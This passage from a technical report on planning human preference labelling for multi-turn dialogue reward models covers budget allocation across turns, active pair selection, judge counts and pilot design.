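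*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) used several models to label a whole multi-turn preference dataset. The evaluator trained on it beat existing ones on several multi-turn tests. The researchers also released 600 dialogues with human labels, which other developers can use to check their own judges. But an average over whole dialogues can hide a decline at late turns.

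Model labels therefore remain largely unvalidated deep in a conversation. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of model and human choices between sibling replies at each turn, in ordinary text conversations of eight turns or more, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

Before buying labels in bulk, a collector can check whether a model agrees with people less at late turns than at early ones. Two newcomers could each judge the same 800 pairs, 400 at turn 1 and 400 at turn 8. Under the assumed times, this would take about 87 hours and cost $2,400 to $7,800 at Community Alignment's rates. Model labels for those pairs would cost about $25. If the model agrees with the two people less at turn 8, but they also agree less with each other, the late pairs may simply be harder. If only the model's agreement falls, the collector should keep paying people to judge the late turns.

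## Dividing a labelling budget across depth

A collector who pays people for late comparisons must decide how many to buy at each turn. Most projects settle this indirectly, through rules about how conversations grow. A collector can instead work out the best numbers first, then look for rules that come close to them.

### Rules that collectors already use

A cap on tree size limits the labour spent on any one opening message, but it also limits depth. Suppose a project can collect 9,000 messages, with two replies to each user message and one of them continued. A cap of nine messages gives 1,000 trees with a pair of replies at each of three turns. A cap of 12 gives 750 trees with a pair at each of four turns. Both caps give 3,000 pairs, but adding the fourth turn reduces the number of opening messages by a quarter.

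OpenAssistant's preference for messages with fewer than two replies came from a setting for "lonely children". A message's replies are its children in the tree, and a child without siblings is lonely because it has no other reply to be compared with. Kilcher and colleagues set the "lonely children count" to 2 and list a "p lonely child extension" of 0.75 without defining it. Other settings beginning with "p" are probabilities, so the software probably applied this preference three-quarters of the time.

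Adding a second reply to a message that already has one completes a pair with one new message, while creating a pair one turn deeper takes three: a follow-up and two replies. A rule that favours completing pairs therefore produces them with fewer messages, but volunteers spend their time widening trees instead of lengthening them.

PRISM showed more sibling replies at turn 1 than at later turns. This let participants choose among several models, but it left few pairs at depth. It also saved no labour, because ranking four replies instead of two takes another 90 seconds under the assumed times and adds about 2.8 comparisons' worth of information, whether at turn 1 or turn 5. A collector who is short of late comparisons can therefore move the extra replies to later turns without collecting less information per hour.

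Requiring a minimum number of turns guarantees some depth, but it partly postpones the dropouts. PRISM asked for two to ten turns, and Community Alignment's conversations had two to four. By the earlier estimate, 35% of PRISM's conversations ended at turn 2, as soon as the rules allowed. People who already have their answer may also write filler to reach the minimum. A maximum rules out comparisons at later turns.

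Only one of these rules, starting some of the labelling from ready-made histories, lets a collector buy comparisons at turn 5 without paying for turns 1 to 4. But the person who wanted the answer no longer judges the replies, and the history may come from a different assistant.

### How many comparisons to buy at each turn

Suppose a developer wants to measure a reward model's average accuracy over several turns, giving turn $t$ a weight of $w_t$. Let $n_t$ be the number of usable comparisons there, $c_t$ the cost of each, and $s_t$ the noise in a single result, measured as a standard deviation. If the results are independent, the variance of the weighted average is

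$$V = \sum_t \frac{w_t^2 s_t^2}{n_t}$$

One more comparison at turn $t$ lowers $V$ by about $w_t^2 s_t^2 / n_t^2$, so each second spent there lowers it by $w_t^2 s_t^2 / (c_t n_t^2)$. In the best plan this figure is the same at every turn, because otherwise the collector could improve the plan by moving some time from one turn to another. It follows that $n_t$ must be proportional to $w_t s_t / \sqrt{c_t}$. With a total budget of $B$,

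$$n_t = B \times \frac{w_t s_t / \sqrt{c_t}}{\sum_j w_j s_j \sqrt{c_j}}$$

Survey statisticians use the same rule to divide interviews among regions. Because the rule uses the square root of cost, a turn where each comparison costs four times as much gets half as many comparisons and twice the money.

The table shows 100 hours divided over five turns with equal weights and equal noise. The first three columns of comparisons assume newcomers, who need 90 seconds at turn 1 and 30 more at each later turn. The last column assumes live workers, who need 150 seconds per turn and lose 30% of conversations after each turn.

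| Turn | By the formula | Equal numbers | Equal hours | Live workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 626 | 480 | 800 | 865 |
| 2 | 542 | 480 | 600 | 606 |
| 3 | 485 | 480 | 480 | 424 |
| 4 | 443 | 480 | 400 | 297 |
| 5 | 410 | 480 | 343 | 208 |
| Margin on the average | 1.89 points | 1.91 points | 1.91 points | 2.16 points |

The margins are for a reward model that is 65% accurate at every turn. The formula barely improves on buying the same number of comparisons at each turn, so a collector can use equal numbers for simplicity. The live design does worse mainly because it produces so few late comparisons. Its margin at turn 5 is 6.5 points, compared with 4.6 under the formula.

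The weights affect the allocation more than the costs do. If turns 4 and 5 count twice as much as the others, the formula gives 429, 371, 332, 606 and 561 comparisons for turns 1 to 5. A developer could base the weights on how often real users reach each turn, or give extra weight to depths where mistakes do the most harm. Either way, the choice is a judgment about what the data are for, so it cannot be determined by a pilot.

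Noise hardly changes how the budget should be divided when comparisons are used to test accuracy, because a single result has a standard deviation of 0.48 when the model is right 65% of the time and 0.50 when it is right 55% of the time. Noise matters more in training, where the earlier factor of $(2a-1)^2$ for a label that is right with probability $a$ makes $s$ equal to $1/(2a-1)$. If labels are right 80% of the time at turn 1 and 70% at turn 5, $s$ rises from 1.67 to 2.5, and turn 5 should get 50% more comparisons than it otherwise would.

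As $a$ falls towards 50%, $s$ grows without limit, so under this formula the collector would spend nearly the whole budget on a turn where people are guessing. It would be better to improve the instructions for that turn or accept that the replies are equally good.

The formula also treats each turn as a separate problem. If a reward model can apply what it learns at turn 1 to turn 5, as Anthropic's nearly flat accuracy across turns suggests, the formula undervalues cheap early comparisons. It is therefore a better guide to building a test set than a training set.

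### When later turns depend on earlier ones

A live single-path design that produces 410 comparisons at turn 5 must produce at least that many at every earlier turn. With 70% survival per turn, it would have to start about 1,700 conversations, which would take nearly 200 hours.

Branching can replace the conversations that end. If people follow up 70% of the replies they are asked to continue, the collector needs to ask them to continue an average of 1.43 replies per message (1/0.7) to keep the number of conversations steady. That means asking them to continue both replies 43% of the time. At 150 seconds per comparison, 100 hours would then cover 480 trees, with about 480 comparisons at each turn.

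However, the late comparisons would come from far fewer opening messages. Some trees would end early while others grew several branches, and only about half would still have a conversation at turn 5. The 480 comparisons at that turn would come from only about 240 opening messages. The estimate also leaves out the time people need to reread a conversation when they return to another branch.

A mixed plan gets late comparisons from more varied sources. Suppose live workers spend 60 of the 100 hours and start 519 conversations. Newcomers then spend the other 40 hours comparing replies in logged conversations, at whichever turns have too few comparisons.

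| Turn | From live workers | From newcomers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 519 | 0 | 519 |
| 2 | 363 | 67 | 430 |
| 3 | 254 | 176 | 430 |
| 4 | 178 | 252 | 430 |
| 5 | 125 | 305 | 430 |

The margin on the five-turn average is 1.98 points, compared with 2.16 for the live design and 1.89 if only newcomers were used. With these timings, live hours are worth buying only for what newcomers can't provide, such as conversations with the developer's own assistant and judgments from people who know what they wanted.

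There is a statistical reason to keep some of the more expensive labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies how to split a budget between correct answers and people's preferences among AI outputs. If the share of correct answers is negligible, the estimate doesn't converge on the right value, however much data the collector buys. Live workers' choices aren't correct answers, but the same problem would arise if newcomers all misread late conversations in the same way, because adding more newcomers would make the result more precise without correcting the error.

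A collector with no suitable logs can ask new people to resume the project's own conversations. Someone who resumes a conversation that ended at turn 3 needs 90 seconds to read it, 60 to write a follow-up and 90 to compare the replies. A comparison at turn 4 therefore takes 240 seconds, instead of the 1,108 it takes when starting a new conversation. But only about 76 of the 519 conversations would end at turn 3, so the collector would have to resume each of them more than three times to get 252 comparisons. The new people would also be continuing conversations that the original authors had finished with.

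### Letting a model choose the comparisons

After deciding how many comparisons to buy at a turn, a labelling team must still choose which pairs to compare. *Active learning* methods train a model on the labels collected so far and use it to choose the next pairs, to avoid paying for answers the model could have predicted.

One approach is to look for pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. It uses an *ensemble*, a group of reward models, or of small add-ons to one model, trained on the same labels from different starting points. Suppose three members give reply A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of beating reply B. A label would show which prediction is closer to the truth. If all three give A a 50% chance, they all predict a toss-up, and one more label would add little information. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so the spread among the members is needed to tell them apart.

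The other approach, *optimal experimental design*, seeks pairs that cover many kinds of difference. It describes each reply by a list of numeric features and each pair by the difference $z$ between the two lists. The information from a set of comparisons is roughly

$$M = \sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}$$

A *D-optimal* design chooses the pairs that make the determinant of $M$ as large as possible, which keeps the overall uncertainty about the features' weights small. Suppose each pair of replies differs by one unit in either length or warmth, but not both. Four pairs that differ in length give a determinant of 4 × 0 = 0, because no pair differs in warmth. Three length pairs and one warmth pair give 3 × 1 = 3, and two of each give 2 × 2 = 4, the largest possible with four pairs.

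In principle, a D-optimal design could allocate labelling to the right depth without a quota. If one of the reward model's features recorded whether a reply contradicts an earlier message, pairs that differ in that feature would exist only at later turns, and the design would select some of them. If the features didn't capture such contradictions, the design would have no basis for favouring those pairs.

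Neither score accounts for how long a comparison takes. A collector should divide the score by that time. A pair at turn 5 takes a newcomer 2.3 times as long as one at turn 1, so the collector would choose it only if it were at least 2.3 times as informative.

### What the experiments saved

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) generated sixteen replies to each message and requested a label for the pair on which 100 ensemble members disagreed most. They updated both the assistant and the reward model after every 64 labels. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method that used 200,000. If the same reduction held for human comparisons taking 90 seconds each, it would save at least 4,500 hours.

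Part of the gain came from the frequent updates, which ensured that labels always concerned the assistant's current behaviour. Asghari and colleagues tested a version with the same updates but randomly chosen pairs, and it also beat the standard method by a wide margin. The labels came from a reward model that stood in for people and followed the same preference formula the researchers used in their own models. Real people follow such a formula less closely, so the saving could be smaller. The paper's projected thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.

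*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules on replies from 30 models, with a language model as the judge. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on tests scored from 0 to 1. The paper treats differences below 0.008 for assistants and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

| Pairs chosen | Assistant | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
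| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| For the greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| By a method that seeks the two best replies | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| For the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random for training an assistant, and did not clearly improve on random choice for training a reward model. Looking for the two best replies was worse than random for both, because comparisons between two strong answers gave a weak training signal. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules produced a better assistant than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, so the saving in labels is likely to be much smaller for a reward model.

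*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable saving. Its method selected the messages on which an assistant's replies were most unpredictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted difference in quality. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave little or no advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The method did stop one small model from losing its general abilities in some runs.

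The two studies may disagree because they drew on different pools of replies. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among 30 models of very different strength, so a good rule could help a lot. Oh and colleagues chose among one assistant's own replies, which probably differed less. Their measure of unpredictability also adds up over every word of a reply, so it tends to favour messages with long answers, which take people longer to read.

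The best rule for choosing pairs can also change during a project. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selected from Anthropic's existing human comparisons in batches of 50. A D-optimal design did well early and then stalled because it did not use the labels as they came in. Choosing by uncertainty started slowly but caught up. A sensible compromise is to start with varied pairs, then choose by uncertainty once the reward model has learned enough to estimate it.

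None of these experiments shows whether the savings hold at later turns. Asghari and colleagues list multi-turn conversation as future work. Their method, like that of Melikidze and colleagues, chooses between replies to a given message, not between messages, so neither method could shift labelling work from turn 1 to turn 5. Two of the studies used Anthropic's data, which contain conversations of many lengths, but neither reports its gains by turn.

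Active selection may bring smaller gains at depth. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that active methods should perform similarly on very noisy data, and late comparisons may well be noisier. It also found that the same preference dataset could be the best of three for one model and the worst for another. A collector who plans to release a dataset, or reuse it with a later assistant, therefore has reason to choose many pairs at random.

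For now, these methods are safest when used within a turn. The collector sets a quota for each turn, has models write more replies than people will see, and uses a selection rule to choose which two to show. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) recommends a similar process, with a large pool of replies and labels for only the most informative pairs. Generating the extra replies takes computation but no human time.

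Asking people to choose from the large pool themselves is less attractive. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends using more candidates per message when human labels are scarce, partly because a tournament can find the best of $N$ replies in about $\log_2 N$ comparisons. But $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. A knockout among eight replies has three rounds and takes seven comparisons, since each comparison eliminates one reply. The advice may still suit images, which people can scan quickly, but eight long answers at turn 5 would take a newcomer eight minutes.

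### More pairs or more judges

The collector also has to choose between labelling new pairs and getting second opinions on old ones. Dorner and Hardt (2024) address this choice for testing reward models in *Don't Label Twice*. To find the better of two models that make yes-or-no decisions, it is best to label as many items as possible once each. They proved this for large budgets and checked it numerically for smaller ones.

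Suppose one reward model is truly 10 points more accurate than another, and each label is right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labelers. Wrong labels reduce the measured lead to 6.8 points on average. Taking the majority of three labels per pair raises it to 8.6 points, an increase of 27%. But for the same number of labels, this covers only a third as many pairs, which makes the margin of error 73% wider.

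Dorner and Hardt note an exception when the items are expensive, which applies to late turns. Precision depends on the square of the visible lead, so three labels are worthwhile if they raise the total cost per pair by less than 61% (1.27² ≈ 1.61).

| Source of a pair at turn 4 | Cost with one label | Cost with three | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logged conversation | 180 s | 540 s | 200% |
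| Live, earlier comparisons also useful | 386 s | 746 s | 93% |
| Live, only turn 4 useful | 1,108 s | 1,468 s | 32% |

Adding two more judges is justified only in the last row. A developer who has paid for a live conversation just to reach turn 4 should get more than one opinion on it. With a large log, the developer should move on to the next conversation instead.

Studies of other kinds of labelling mostly favour labelling more items over labelling the same items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that judging $n$ documents once gave more stable rankings than judging half as many twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used emotion labels, spreading the budget over many items beat concentrating it at all 15 budget levels tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them. Additional labels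 on the same item also helped less and less. The evidence Dorner and Hardt review on labels for training is mixed, though one study of language models with realistic label noise favoured single labels.

The answer changes if the developer wants to know how opinion divides. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models using the patterns of disagreement in five datasets. One or a few judges per item usually worked best for scoring how often models matched the majority answer, but more than ten usually worked better for scoring how well models matched the full spread of answers. On a set of social media comments, majority scoring took 2,500 judgments, one per comment, while scoring the full spread took 1,000, with 120 people judging each of about eight comments.

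Eight conversations can't represent everything people discuss at turn 5, so the second result is not a guide to designing a preference dataset. Pandita and colleagues also did not test their plans on newly collected data, and later work suggests that their budgets may be too low. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the same people judging many items, which raised both the budget required and the best number of judges. On one toxicity dataset, the best number rose from 9 to 20. A developer interested in disagreement can have many judges label each pair in a small set, and one judge label each of the rest.

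### Running a pilot

With live workers and a limit of five turns, a pilot of 100 conversations takes about 11.6 hours and yields about 277 comparisons, and those hours belong in the budget. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) likewise counts the random labels that start each selection method toward that method's total when comparing methods. It also counts a pair judged on three qualities as three labels, which is useful to remember when a project asks for several ratings.

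1. Before collecting anything, choose the weights for the turns, the dates or spending levels at which to review the plan, and the conditions for stopping.
2. Set aside a random share of opening messages for testing. A selection rule must not choose these comparisons, because a test made of difficult pairs would make the reward model look worse than it is.
3. For every message, record its parent, turn, author and model, and the time spent writing it. For every judgment, record the replies on screen and their order, the full ranking or tie, the judge, and separate times for reading the history and comparing the replies.
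4. Record why each conversation ended, why any comparison was discarded, and whether the pair was chosen at random or by a model.
5. Ask a second person to judge 50 pairs at turn 1 and 50 at turn 5, without seeing the first person's choice. This takes newcomers about 4.2 hours.
6. Calculate the survival rate, usable share and cost at each turn, and divide the remaining budget.

Timing each turn separately matters because an overall average could hide a steep rise with depth.

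The first estimates will be rough. If 70% of conversations continue after each turn, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of 9 percentage points on the first survival rate. Only about 34 of them will reach turn 4, so the margin on the next rate is 15 points. The collector should update the survival and cost estimates as the budget is spent, perhaps at a quarter, half and three-quarters, and immediately after any change in pay or instructions. Each time, they can recalculate the target for the whole project, subtract the comparisons they already have, and spend the remaining money on the shortfall.

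Noise takes longer to measure. If two people agree on a share $g$ of pairs and make mistakes independently, the noise $s$ is $1/\sqrt{2g-1}$. Agreement of 73% at turn 1 and 60% at turn 5 would give $s$ values of 1.47 and 2.24. But with 50 pairs at each turn, the margin of error on the difference in agreement is about 18 points, so this 13-point gap could be chance. A small project should treat noise as equal across turns unless the gap is very large.

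Misjudging the noise at one depth does little damage. If noise at turn 5 is twice as high as elsewhere, but the collector divides the 100 hours as if it were equal, the margin of error on the weighted average is only about 6% wider than under the best plan. Running out of late conversations does much more damage, so survival deserves more attention than noise.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) uses pilot data to simulate many collections with different numbers of items and judges, then checks how often each combination would detect a difference between two models. A collector could do the same for each turn before committing the rest of the budget.

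For a test set, the developer can stop collecting comparisons at a turn once the margin of error there is small enough. Stopping as soon as the result looks good would be a mistake, because chance makes some early results look better than they are. For a training set, the developer can train one reward model on half of the comparisons and another on all of them, then test both on the reserved conversations. If doubling the data improved accuracy at turn 5 by less than the smallest gain worth paying for, more of the same comparisons probably aren't worth buying. The test has to be large enough to detect a gain of that size, because a smaller test could miss a real improvement.
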